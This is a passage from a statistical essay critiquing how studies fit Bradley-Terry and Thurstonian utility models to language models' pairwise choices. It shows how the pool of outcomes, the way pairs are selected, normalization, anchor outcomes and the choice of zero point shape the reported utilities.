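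Suppose now that a beats c in 90% of answers instead of 69%, while a still beats b, and b still beats c, in 60%. This could happen if a and c are two sums of money, which are easy to compare, and b is a kayak. The observed totals are 1.5 for a, 1.0 for b and 0.5 for c. By symmetry the scores are equally spaced, and the spacing g must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-2g}} = 1.5$$

The solution is g ≈ 0.76. Adding c has almost doubled the gap between a and b, and the fitted scores now predict that a will beat b 68% of the time, although the language model still chooses a over b 60% of the time.

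In a different case, a beats b in 60% of answers and b beats c in 80%, but a and c are tied at 50%. The win rates sum to 1.1 for a, 1.2 for b and 0.7 for c, and b's fitted utility is 0.14 nats higher than a's. Reading these utilities as preferences would suggest that the model prefers b to a, although it usually picks a when the two are compared directly.

| Case | Observed: a over b, b over c, a over c | Fitted: a over b, b over c, a over c | Score of a minus score of b, without c | The same, with c |
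|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–60–90 | 60%, 60%, 90% | 68%, 68%, 82% | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 60–80–50 | 60%, 80%, 50% | 47%, 67%, 63% | 0.41 | −0.14 |

The order changes in the 60–80–50 case because a balanced Bradley-Terry fit always ranks outcomes by their total wins. If we add to both sides of the equation the half win an outcome would score against a copy of itself, the right side becomes the same increasing function of the score for every outcome, so a higher total means a higher score. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, both prove versions of this result. Procaccia and colleagues note that this ranking resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many rivals each voter places below them. A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that adding similar candidates can change the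 winner.

The same weakness affects pools of outcomes. Take the 60–80–50 case and add an outcome d, which loses to a in 80% of answers and ties with b. The totals are now 1.9 for a and 1.7 for b, so a ranks first again. Adding a near-copy of c, with the same win rates, changes the totals to 2.4 and 2.5, and b overtakes a again. If a pool contains several versions of the same policy or the same natural disaster, comparisons with that kind of outcome are counted several times in ranking everything else.

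Developers most often fit Bradley-Terry scores when they train reward models from human preferences, and Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated the effect in that setting. They had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They then trained a reward model, which predicts a score for each text, on comparisons of the descriptions, and trained it again after adding near-copies of some of them. Descriptions about romance had the highest average reward the first time, and those about art had the highest the second time. The researchers built this case to show the problem and make no claim about how often it occurs in practice.

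Procaccia and colleagues give each option a weight equal to the share of all possible options that lie closer to it than to any other option in the data. Near-copies split one weight between them, and the paper proves that adding a near-copy barely changes the weighted fit. With these weights, the average rewards in the Paris experiment stayed roughly the same. To use this method in a study of utilities, researchers would have to define a distance between outcomes and decide which outcomes count as possible. The scores would still depend on that decision, but readers could see what it was.

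In a large pool, the direct comparison between two outcomes a and b has very little influence on the fitted gap between their utilities. Each third outcome k gives an indirect estimate of the gap, which is the log-odds of a against k minus the log-odds of b against k. If all N outcomes are nearly tied and every pair has the same number of answers, the fitted gap is a weighted average in which the direct comparison has weight 2/N and each indirect estimate has weight 1/N. The direct comparison therefore has two thirds of the weight with three outcomes, but only 1.4% with 144. This is harmless when the utility model is right, because the direct and indirect comparisons all estimate the same gap. When the utility model is wrong, the fitted gap mostly reflects how a and b each fare against the rest of the pool.

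Data that fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly seem to be rare. Tang and colleagues tested eight datasets, including chess, tennis and Go results and 1.5 million human votes comparing answers from 129 chatbots. For most of the datasets, they fitted scores to half of the games and checked whether those scores improved the predictions of a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the other half. The scores would not help if the Bradley-Terry model were right. They rejected the model on all eight datasets, though for the chatbot votes they had to use a different set of extra features. Because the datasets record games and human judgements, these results don't show how well the Bradley-Terry model describes a language model's own choices.

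### Fits that hide the problem

Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model also gives each outcome its own variance, so it can match all three pairs exactly in the 60–60–90 case. If a and c have standard deviations of 1, then b needs a standard deviation of about 3.4, with means of 0.91 for a, 0 for b and −0.91 for c. The large variance makes both comparisons with b noisy, while a is still chosen over c 90% of the time.

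The fit is now perfect, so no measure of fit would reveal the change. The gap between the means of a and b is 0.91 with c in the pool, but it would be 0.36 with a and b alone and both standard deviations set to 1. The predicted probability is 60% in both pools because the larger variance offsets the larger gap. A reader who looks only at the means would think the preference had become two and a half times as strong.

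Even with c in the pool, the choices do not determine the gap between a and b. If c's standard deviation is half of a's, the model again matches the choices exactly, with b's standard deviation about 2.7 times a's and a gap of 0.73. This is possible because a pool of fewer than four outcomes has fewer pairs than the model has free parameters. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of N outcomes. A Thurstonian model has a mean and a variance for each outcome, less one parameter for the arbitrary zero and one for the arbitrary unit, which leaves 2N − 2 free parameters.

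| Outcomes in the pool | Free parameters | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 144 | 286 | 10,296 |
| 500 | 998 | 124,750 |

In a pool of hundreds of outcomes, there are far more pairs than parameters, so adjusting the variances is no longer enough to fit every pair. As with the bicycles and ponies, adding a canoe that the model consistently ranks just below the kayak would force the kayak's variance down, which would also change the fitted means of the kayak and the money.

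A Thurstonian model cannot fit the 60–80–50 case even with free variances, because the case violates moderate stochastic transitivity. Its best predictions are 55% for both of a's comparisons, and it only approaches them as a's standard deviation grows without limit. It still ranks a above b, whereas the Bradley-Terry model reverses them. Two standard methods can therefore give opposite rankings of a language model's preferences from the same answers.

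Yamasaki proposes fitting the curve that turns a gap between scores into a win probability, rather than fixing it in advance. The algorithm alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the curve, which can take any shape that never falls. In the 60–60–90 case, it would leave the spacing at 0.76 and fit a curve that gives 60% for one step and 90% for two. The predictions would then be exact, but a gap of 0.76 would no longer mean odds of about 2 to 1, and a new outcome could change the curve as well as the scores. No such curve fits the 60–80–50 case, because a would have to beat c at least as often as b does.

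### Which pairs the researchers ask about

The examples so far assume that the researchers ask about every pair equally often. With 500 outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 7% of the pairs, or about 36 comparisons per outcome. They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted utilities to the answers. They then looked for new pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had few comparisons so far. If too few pairs qualified, they loosened both limits and, if necessary, added random pairs. After each batch, they fitted the utilities again and repeated the search.

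Mazeika and colleagues report that selecting pairs with this algorithm predicts choices better than selecting the same number at random. This makes sense, because asking whether a model prefers a kayak to an asteroid impact reveals little. But it also gives the pool another way to affect the utilities, since adding an outcome changes the fitted means and therefore which pairs the algorithm selects, including pairs of old outcomes.

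This selection can change the result even when the pool stays the same. In the 60–60–90 case, suppose the algorithm has asked the model to compare a with b and b with c. The fitted means of a and c are now the furthest apart, so the algorithm is likely to leave that pair out. If it does, the other two pairs fit perfectly, with gaps of 0.41 each. The scores predict that a beats c 69% of the time, and the algorithm never measures the true figure, which is 90%. If the random starting set includes the pair a and c, the gap between a and b is 0.76 instead of 0.41. In the 60–80–50 case, the order of a and b depends on whether the algorithm asks about a and c.

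Collecting more answers does not necessarily correct the order of the fitted utilities. Tang and colleagues show that when some pairs meet more often than others, Bradley-Terry scores can put players in the wrong order even with unlimited data and even when the true win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Wu and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this, because it assumes the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

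Choosing pairs based on earlier answers adds a further complication. Education researchers have studied it because some exam boards and schools grade essays by comparing them in pairs. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) note that adaptive selection makes the observations depend on one another and can bias the estimates. They also cite a warning that it inflates the usual reliability scores for such rankings. They prove that their Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model converges under adaptive selection, as long as the algorithm sometimes picks a pair at random. Mazeika and colleagues' random starting set serves a similar purpose, though its share of the questions shrinks with every batch.

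The appendix by Mazeika and colleagues also describes an optional last step. The algorithm adds the fitted model's confident predictions for pairs the language model was never asked about to the data, as if they were answers, and fits the utilities again. If the fitted model is misspecified, this step treats some of its errors as evidence.

### What high coherence scores rule out

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argued that utilities describe language models well, mainly on the basis of coherence measures. They sampled random triples of outcomes and estimated the probability of a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest of the models they tested, this probability was below 1%. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models, reaching 92% accuracy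 for GPT-4o.

These results show that the choices have a common order. They also make it unlikely that a change of pool would reverse the order of outcomes that are far apart, such as the kayak and the asteroid. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the gaps between fitted utilities. In the 60–60–90 case, the majority choices contain no cycle, and the Bradley-Terry scores correctly predict the direction of all three. Both measures would be perfect, but the gap between a and b would still depend on whether c was in the pool.

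Gaps between utilities matter most for results like the exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form U = A ln(N) + B to the utilities of saving N people from each country. If two curves have the same slope A, the exchange rate is e^(g/A), where g is the gap between them. Suppose a change in the pool of outcomes widened this gap by the same factor as in the 60–60–90 case, where the gap grew from 0.41 to 0.76, and left the slope unchanged. A rate of 10 to 1 would become about 73 to 1. If the change also multiplied the slope by that factor, the rate would stay at 10 to 1. The accuracy score can't be used to tell which of these would happen.

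The coherence measures also depend on the pool. Cycles are most likely among nearly tied outcomes, and a random triple from a pool that ranges from global devastation to a free apartment in New York will seldom contain three outcomes that are nearly tied. Held-out accuracy has a similar weakness, because the held-out pairs come from the same pool. This applies even to Zhou and Ackerman, who set aside a fixed 5% of all pairs before their algorithm chose any questions, and so did not test only on the kind of pairs it tends to choose.

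Autenrieth's study of GPT-5.1 reports that 99.78% of sampled triples were free of cycles, but that the fitted utilities matched the majority choice in only 92.79% of pairs. The fit therefore disagrees with the model's majority choices in about 740 of the 10,296 pairs. With ten answers per pair, many of these may be near-ties that went one way by chance. Others could resemble the 60–80–50 case, in which the choices have no cycle but the fitted order is still wrong.

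In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) provide more direct evidence of misfit. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making seven-step "ladders" from least to most desirable. They checked the ladders with another language model and kept 100. They then asked models to compare the steps of each ladder with each other, and then every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder.

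When the models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. If choices depended only on the difference between two fixed scores, a better step would also do at least as well as a worse one against every outside statement. But the win rate rose or stayed the same at every step up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, the figures were 99.0% and 41.3%.

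The 59.5% comes from a strict test, since a single dip of five percentage points, or one answer in twenty, counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted the closest curve that runs in only one direction, and it accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates on average, so most of the dips are probably small. Outcome-specific variances could also explain some of them. However, a step that always wins or always loses passes the test without showing much, and the results are still hard to reconcile with an exact Bradley-Terry model. Among models without reasoning, 68% of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom, so a pool with more outcomes about personal freedom would probably force larger compromises.

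*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found a similar contrast in choices between investments. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to 1.000, but the choices still violated independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

### Refitting on part of the pool

Researchers can measure how the pool affects the fit without asking a model any new questions. They fit utilities to all the answers, delete some outcomes and every comparison that includes them, and fit again. The remaining choices are the same, so any change in the gaps between the remaining utilities comes from the fit. Comparing gaps is better than comparing the utilities themselves, because researchers often shift utilities to average zero over the pool, and deleting an outcome then moves all of them. For a Thurstonian fit, comparing predicted win probabilities is even safer, because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

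Some of the movement will be sampling error. To estimate how much, researchers can randomly resample the recorded answers for each pair and repeat both fits on each new set. If choices among three outcomes follow a Bradley-Terry model with win rates of 60%, 60% and 69%, and each pair has 20 answers, deleting c would typically move the gap between a and b by about 0.26 nats through chance alone. The 0.35-nat shift in the 60–60–90 case would not stand out against that. With 80 answers per pair, the typical chance movement falls to 0.13 nats, and the shift would be fairly clear.

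If researchers delete a random half of a large pool of outcomes, the remaining half closely resembles the whole. Outcomes a and b are still compared with a similar mix of outcomes, so the gap between their fitted utilities should hardly change, even if the utility model is badly misspecified. Stability under random deletion is therefore weak evidence that the gap would stay the same in a different kind of pool. Unbalanced deletions are more informative, such as removing all the disasters, or all the outcomes about money except the two under study.

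No published study of a language model's utilities appears to have run this test. Mazeika and colleagues had suitable data, because they added outcomes about reversed preferences and recomputed all the utilities. They could compare the gaps between the original outcomes before and after the addition.

Autenrieth's study is the best candidate for a full test because it covers every pair of its 144 teaching scenarios, so any subset also has all its pairs. Most studies that choose pairs adaptively have too few comparisons within a small subset to fit it well. A random half of Autenrieth's scenarios would have 2,556 pairs with ten answers each. If the scenarios were nearly tied, chance would change a typical utility gap between two scenarios by only about 0.07 nats from the full fit to the half. The true figure would be higher because pairs with lopsided answers provide less information. Even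 so, shifts as large as those in the three-outcome examples should be easy to see. To test an unbalanced subset, one could remove the 48 scenarios that contradict an educational principle, leaving 96 scenarios and 4,560 pairs.

The complete design would also let a researcher separate the effect of the fit from the effect of which pairs are asked about. The researcher could run Mazeika and colleagues' selection algorithm once with all 144 scenarios and once with a subset, looking up the recorded answer for each pair instead of asking GPT-5.1 again. If the gaps moved more than they did when every pair was included, the difference would come from the choice of pairs. The result would apply to one model and to scenarios about teaching, which are much more alike than the kayaks, government policies and human lives in Mazeika and colleagues' pool. A pool that varied would need its own test.

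## How normalized scales depend on the pool

Adding an outcome to the pool can change the published utilities even when the fit matches every choice exactly. Pairwise choices don't fully determine the scale, so researchers have to set the rest themselves, often using an average and a spread calculated over the pool.

### What the choices leave open

If a study recorded only which outcome of each pair a language model prefers, any numbers in the right order would represent its preferences. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 would fit those preferences as well as 1, 2 and 300. Mazeika and colleagues describe utility functions in their background section as unique up to a monotonic transformation. Random-utility models restrict the numbers much more, because they convert the gap between two utilities into a choice probability.

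In the Bradley-Terry model, the choices determine the gaps between utilities, leaving only the origin free. The same is true of a Thurstonian model in which all outcomes share one variance, once researchers choose that variance. Nutter and colleagues set σ, the standard deviation of each outcome's utility, to 1, so a gap of 1 between two outcomes means a win rate of 76%. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025), a statistics paper, also sets σ to 1, because the choices cannot determine it. But its σ is the standard deviation of the difference between two utilities, so a gap of 1 means a win rate of 84%.

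Both papers use the noise level to set the unit of their scales. Mazeika and colleagues fit separate variances, so they have no common noise level to use, and the unit of their scale remains free. L. L. Thurstone raised the general problem in *The Measurement of Value* (1954). Values have no physical magnitude, so a scale for them first needs a subjective unit of measurement. Economists who measure utility face the same difficulty.

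A unit based on noise depends on how decisive the language model is. If a model answers with a single token, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds in every prompt, and the Bradley-Terry gaps grow accordingly. Researchers who compare several models may therefore prefer to divide by the standard deviation of the utilities, but this loses information. If further training made all of a model's choices noisier in the same proportion, its standardized means would not change, and a reader could detect the difference only from the variances. Nutter and colleagues wanted to measure exactly this kind of damage, so they had good reason to keep σ at 1.

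### What one added outcome does

Suppose a pool has four outcomes with raw utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is 1.12. Standardizing subtracts the mean from each utility and divides the result by the standard deviation, which puts neighbouring outcomes 0.89 apart. If the pool also includes an asteroid impact at −10, and the other four raw utilities stay the same, the mean falls to −0.8 and the standard deviation rises to 4.71. The same neighbours are then only 0.21 apart, and the standardized utility of the outcome with a raw utility of 0 rises from −1.34 to +0.17.

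Min-max scaling, the other common method, sets the lowest utility in the pool to 0 and the highest to 1. The asteroid's utility becomes 0, and the four old outcomes all fall in the top quarter of the scale.

| Raw utility | Standardized, without asteroid | Standardized, with asteroid | Min-max, without asteroid | Min-max, with asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | – | −1.95 | – | 0 |
| 0 | −1.34 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.77 |
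| 1 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

Adding an outcome at 1.5 would not change the min-max values, since it is neither the best nor the worst, but it would widen the standardized gaps from 0.89 to 1.00. Adding near-copies of existing outcomes also affects only the standardized scale. Min-max scaling depends only on the best and worst outcomes, which are often the ones that the data determine least well.

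The choices hardly constrain the asteroid's utility, but that utility can change every standardized gap between the other outcomes threefold. If every outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the outcome at 0 beats one at −5 in 99.98% of answers, so nobody could tell from twenty answers per pair whether the asteroid belongs at −5, −10 or −20. The standardized gap between the other outcomes would be 0.36 with the asteroid at −5 and 0.12 with it at −20.

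### Which normalization the studies use

Mazeika and colleagues don't state how they fixed the origin and unit of their utilities. To check their correlations, they generated random utilities from a normal distribution between −3 and 3, a range they chose to match their real results. Most standardized utilities would fall in that range, so they may have standardized theirs. The programming tutorial *extracting utility functions from llms*, which reimplements the method, standardizes by subtracting the pool's mean from each fitted mean and dividing by the pool's standard deviation. It also rescales the variances to match, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. The original program probably does something similar, but the tutorial isn't proof of that. Anyone comparing new utilities with the published ones should take the normalization from the original code.

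The tutorial also shows how easily a reader can misinterpret the origin. It had a small model, Llama 3.2, choose between 200 lotteries made from 19 basic outcomes, standardized the lotteries' utilities, and derived the utilities of the basic outcomes from them. "Win \$5" came out at −0.20 and "Get a free coffee" at +0.22. The tutorial's chart draws negative utilities in red, which makes winning \$5 look like a misfortune, but the minus sign means only that winning \$5 ranks below the average lottery in the study. If we drop the five outcomes that begin with "Lose" and re-centre the remaining 14 on their own average, the free coffee also becomes negative, at −0.03.

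Zhou and Ackerman centred the utilities in each of their four pools on a mean of zero, separately for each language model. Three of the pools consist of lives saved, sorted by religion, by species or by country. For the Chinese model MiMo-V2.5-Pro, saving one human has a utility of +2.17 in the species pool, which also includes cockroaches and jellyfish. Saving one person from the United States has a utility of −1.42 in the country pool, where many outcomes save up to 60 people, and saving one Christian has a utility of −2.15 in the religion pool, where outcomes save up to 1,000. The three events are not quite the same, and the model may care about nationality and religion, but nearly all of the difference in utility must come from the pools.

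### Which quantities survive a change of scale

Changing the origin and unit of a utility scale replaces each utility U with cU + d, where c is positive. In a Thurstonian fit, each standard deviation must also be multiplied by c. The table shows how this change affects the quantities that studies report. The last column assumes that researchers normalize over the pool and that adding an outcome does not change the raw gaps between the existing ones.

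| Quantity | New origin | New unit | Can a new outcome change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two outcomes | Same | Same | No |
| Predicted win probability | Same | Same | No |
| Ratio of two utility differences | Same | Same | No |
| Exchange rate from fitted curves | Same | Same | No |
| Pearson correlation between two sets of utilities | Same | Same | Yes |
| Rank within the pool | Same | Same | Yes |
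| Difference between two utilities | Same | Changes | Yes |
| Squared error of a fitted curve | Same | Changes | Yes |
| Sign of a utility | Changes | Same | Yes |
| Ratio of two utilities | Changes | Same | Yes |
| Cosine similarity of uncentred utilities | Changes | Same | Yes |
| Size of a utility, for example in standard deviations | Changes | Changes | Yes |

Ratios of utility differences are the basic quantities that normalization leaves unchanged. In the asteroid example, the gap from 1 to 3 is twice the gap from 0 to 1 in every column of the earlier table. Whether "the model values this twice as much as that" is true can change with the normalization, because the claim compares two distances from an arbitrary zero.

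**Exchange rates.** The log curves behind Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, have a separate a and b for each good. To find how many units of good i are worth N<sub>j</sub> units of good j, set the two utilities equal and solve:

$$\ln N_i = \frac{a_j \ln N_j + b_j - b_i}{a_i}$$

A change of scale multiplies every a and b by c and adds d to both b's. Subtracting one b from the other removes d, and c cancels between the numerator and denominator. The rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life therefore doesn't depend on how the team normalized its utilities. It can still depend on the pool if the utility model is misspecified, because changing the pool may then change the fitted gaps between utilities.

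When two curves have different slopes, the exchange rate between them also depends on quantity. Suppose, for illustration, that the curves are 0.5 ln(N) + 1 for lives in one country and 0.4 ln(N) for lives in another. One life from the first country is worth about 12 from the second, but 100 lives from the first are worth about 3,850, or 39 each. A single exchange rate therefore describes only one point on the curves. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one reciprocal rate for each pair of goods, but this doesn't remove the dependence on quantity.

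**Cosine similarity.** To show that larger models have more similar values, Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between lists. The similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional and −1 when they are exact opposites. Suppose one model gives four outcomes the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their rankings are reversed, yet their cosine similarity is 0.29. Adding 10 to every utility changes none of the choices but raises the similarity to 0.98. Subtracting each model's mean from its utilities lowers the similarity to −1.

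Cosine similarity equals the Pearson correlation when utilities are centred, so the result is reliable if the team centred each model's utilities over the full pool. It would not be reliable for a cosine computed on a subset, such as the outcomes about money, without centring again. The paper's second measure of convergence, the standard deviation between the utilities of models with similar capabilities, requires a common unit. Without one, a model with larger utilities could look like an outlier only because its unit was smaller.

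The same caution applies to the team's test of expected utility, which compares the utility of a lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. Although moving the scale's origin leaves the error unchanged, because both values shift by the same amount, changing the unit multiplies it. The reported decline in error among larger models is therefore meaningful only if the models' scales have comparable units.

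**Pearson correlation** doesn't change when utilities are rescaled, but it can change greatly with the choice of outcomes. If both of the models with reversed rankings are given a fifth outcome, the asteroid, at −10, their correlation rises from −1 to 0.91. They still disagree about every pair of ordinary outcomes, and the correlation is high only because both give the asteroid a very low utility.

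Mazeika and colleagues use Pearson correlations to show that GPT-4o's utilities stay stable when they change the language, wording or labels of a prompt. The correlations are high enough to show that the broad order survives. In a pool that includes global devastation and \$500,000, however, the extremes account for much of the correlation, so the utilities of ordinary outcomes could change considerably without lowering it much. Reporting the correlation within narrow bands of the ranking as well would be more informative. The team also had a language model imitate American politicians, and the lowest correlation, between Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, was 0.13. That figure should rise if the pool gains a few disasters that both would reject, and fall if the pool is restricted to the issues on which they disagree.

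Nutter and colleagues partly measured this dependence. They drew 1,000 random samples with replacement from their bank of 500 items, each containing about 316 different items. They refitted the utilities on each sample and recalculated each model's average decisiveness. The spread of these averages shows how much they depend on which items are drawn from the bank. It does not show how they would change with a different kind of item, because every sample comes from the same bank.

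### A cut-off in utility units

A log curve does not fit every good well, so Mazeika and colleagues removed from their exchange-rate plots any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. But multiplying all the utilities by c multiplies the squared error by c². In the asteroid example, the added outcome divides every standardized gap by 4.2 and every squared error by almost 18. A curve with an error of 0.5 would fail the test before the asteroid was added and pass with an error of 0.028 afterwards, although its shape and its scatter relative to the slope would be the same.

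A fixed cut-off is also a poor guide to how accurate an exchange rate is, even within one pool. An error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.22 in utility. Dividing that miss by the slope a converts it to the scale of ln(N). With a slope of 0.5, the result is 0.45, so the quantity is off by a factor of about 1.6. With a slope of 0.1, the quantity is off by a factor of about 9, yet both curves would pass. A better rule would limit the typical miss divided by the slope, because this ratio doesn't change when utilities are rescaled and it translates directly into an error in the exchange rate. The share of variance that a curve explains is also unaffected by rescaling, but it tends to rise when researchers include a wider range of quantities.

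### "High" and "low" as thirds of a ranking

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether outcomes with high utilities motivate a language model. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other models judged the work without knowing about the promised outcomes. Work done for a high-utility outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%.

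Defining "high" and "low" by rank avoids the problem of origin and unit, because changing either one doesn't affect the ranking. Zhou and Ackerman also compared outcomes only within one pool and for one model. But the labels still depend on the other outcomes in the pool. An outcome that ranks 40th of 150 is in the top third, but adding 60 better outcomes would move it to 100th of 210, in the middle third.

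For MiMo-V2.5-Pro, saving one human is among the top three outcomes in the species pool, but saving one American is among the bottom three in the country pool. An almost identical prize would therefore count as "high" in one part of the experiment and "low" in another. In the three pools about saved lives, even the "low" prizes are rescues, so the description of them as dispreferred in the paper's abstract is misleading. The models were often choosing how hard to work for a good outcome compared with a better one.

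This weakens the contrast but probably doesn't explain the null result. The lowest-utility prizes in the policy pool included some that the models seem to reject, such as a nationwide ban on abortion, and a larger utility gap didn't reliably improve the work in any of the four pools. The team also found no improvement when it compared high-utility prizes with a prompt that offered no prize.

Choosing the paired outcomes from different thirds of a pool guarantees which one has the higher utility, but not how large the gap is. The gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23, with a median of 2.32. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether wider gaps had more effect with a single regression across all pools and models, which gave an odds ratio of 1.03 per unit of utility. The size of that ratio is hard to interpret, because a unit of utility may not mean the same thing in a pool of animals as in a pool of policies.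 Their check within each pool is more convincing because it doesn't require a common unit across pools.

### Anchor outcomes

Exam boards have a similar problem when two groups of students sit different tests. They often use the Rasch model, in which the log-odds that a student answers a question correctly equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a student and a question as the two competitors. Each test's scale has its own arbitrary zero point, so the boards put some of the same questions in both tests and use them to convert one scale into the other, a procedure called linking.

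Researchers can link two pools in the same way by including some of the same outcomes in both. These are anchor outcomes. A linear map converts utilities from the second pool to the scale of the first:

$$U_1 = \alpha U_2 + \beta, \qquad \alpha = \frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \beta = m_1 - \alpha m_2$$

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the anchors' utilities in each pool. Psychometricians call this the mean/sigma method. In the asteroid example, the four original outcomes can serve as anchors. The formula gives α = 4.21 and β = −2.06, which return the anchors to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The asteroid moves from −1.95 to −10.29, which shows how far it is from the others on their original scale.

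Two anchors are enough to calculate the map but not to check it, because a straight line passes through any two points. In the 60–60–90 case, adding an outcome c widened the Bradley-Terry gap between a and b from 0.41 to 0.76 nats. If a and b were the only anchors, the map would shrink every other gap in the second pool by almost half, as if the unit had changed. Bradley-Terry scores already share a unit, so α should be close to 1 and researchers need only a shift. An α of 0.53 would be a sign that the fit had changed.

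With three or more anchors, researchers can check whether the anchors keep their relative positions across pools. If the second of three anchors lies a third of the way from the first to the last in one pool and halfway in the other, no linear map can align the two scales. The difference could come from sampling error, a misspecified utility model, or a change in the language model's choices. The raw answers about the anchors help to distinguish these causes, because with fresh prompts those answers should differ between pools only by chance.

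The anchors should cover a wide range of utilities. If two anchors are one unit apart and each has a standard error of 0.1 in the second pool, the gap between them, and therefore the unit, is uncertain by about 14%. This adds an error of about 0.7 to the utility of an outcome five units away. If the anchors were five units apart, the added error would be only about 0.14. Extreme anchors are of little use on their own, however, because an outcome that always wins or always loses has a very uncertain utility. A common rule of thumb in educational testing is that anchors should make up at least a fifth of a test and resemble the whole in content and difficulty. For a pool of 150 outcomes, that would mean at least 30 anchors.

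Zhou and Ackerman's pools would be fairly easy to link because the species pool already includes saving one, two and 60 humans. Adding those three outcomes to the religion and country pools would show where each pool's zero lies relative to the others, and the third anchor would provide a basic check on the conversion between scales. If researchers can also run comparisons between the pools, they can fit all the outcomes together and skip the conversion, but the larger, more varied pool risks a poorer fit.

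Linking works only if the anchors, as a group, keep the same utilities relative to the other outcomes when the pool changes. When one anchor has drifted, exam boards usually drop it and recalculate the map, but researchers who keep dropping anchors until the rest agree can hide a real failure of the utility model. Comparing the anchors with each other won't reveal a drift they all share. For example, if all the anchors are sums of money, adding many disasters to the pool might raise the fitted utility of money relative to everything else. The map would then remove that rise as if it were a change of origin, and all the other outcomes would appear to fall instead. Using several kinds of anchors makes this less likely.

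Anchors also can't supply an absolute zero or make the strength of two language models' preferences comparable. Researchers could set the utility of a kayak to one value in both models and the utility of \$10,000 to another, but they would be assuming that both models have an equally strong preference between the two, which pairwise choices can't test.

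## Valence balance and the search for a zero point

If researchers centred the utilities on the pool's average, a utility of −1.3 means that the outcome is worse than that average, not necessarily that it is bad. The average depends on the pool's valence balance, which is the proportion of good, neutral and bad outcomes in it. A lost umbrella gets a positive utility in a pool of disasters, and a free coffee may get a negative one in a pool of cures and lottery wins. For the same reason, saving a life had a negative utility in two of Zhou and Ackerman's pools.

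### Three places to put the zero

Researchers can put the zero at the pool mean, at a reference outcome such as "nothing changes", or at the neutral point, which divides good outcomes from bad ones. An outcome can be better than no change and still be bad, so the reference outcome and the neutral point can differ, though they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a town's tap water is unsafe to drink three days a week, and a study includes the outcome "the water is unsafe one day a week". Suppose also that we know where neutral is, and that relative to it this outcome has a utility of −0.5 and no change has a utility of −1.5. A mostly pleasant pool adds four good outcomes to these two, with utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A mostly unpleasant pool instead adds one good outcome at 1 and three disasters at −3, −4 and −6. If the utility model fits exactly, the gap between any two outcomes that appear in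 both pools is the same in each.

| Zero placed at | Score in the pleasant pool | Score in the unpleasant pool | Meaning of a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool mean | −1.83 | +1.83 | Better than this pool's average |
| No change | +1.00 | +1.00 | Better than nothing changing |
| Neutral point | −0.50 | −0.50 | Good |

Only the first row depends on the pool. The other two rows differ in sign because they correspond to different questions. For a small event such as receiving \$10, the two questions are nearly the same, since the event is good if it is better than its not happening. For a lasting state of the world, the answers can differ, and Mazeika and colleagues ask about an "implied state of the world" in their prompt even when the outcome is a kayak.

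A reference outcome is the easiest of the three to defend, because researchers can put it in the pool and have the model compare it with every other outcome. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) uses "no change" as the reference outcome in a study of whether a model's utilities change with the context in which a company deploys it. The study covers every pair of 50 outcomes, fits a separate Thurstonian model in each context and sets the utility of "no change" to 0 in all of them.

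This makes the contexts comparable only if the utility of "no change" is the same in all of them. If one context raised that utility by 0.8 and affected nothing else, the other 49 outcomes would all appear to fall by 0.8. The wording of the outcomes can also distort their comparison with "no change". "Sixty giraffes saved" implies that sixty giraffes were in danger, so a model that interprets it as news might reasonably prefer no change, even if it would choose to save giraffes already in danger.

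### The zero point in *AI Wellbeing*

The most prominent claim to have found a neutral point comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Ren, Li and colleagues. They tested 56 models and report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. *Fortune* (2026) describes the result slightly more cautiously, saying that models have a clear boundary "for the most part".

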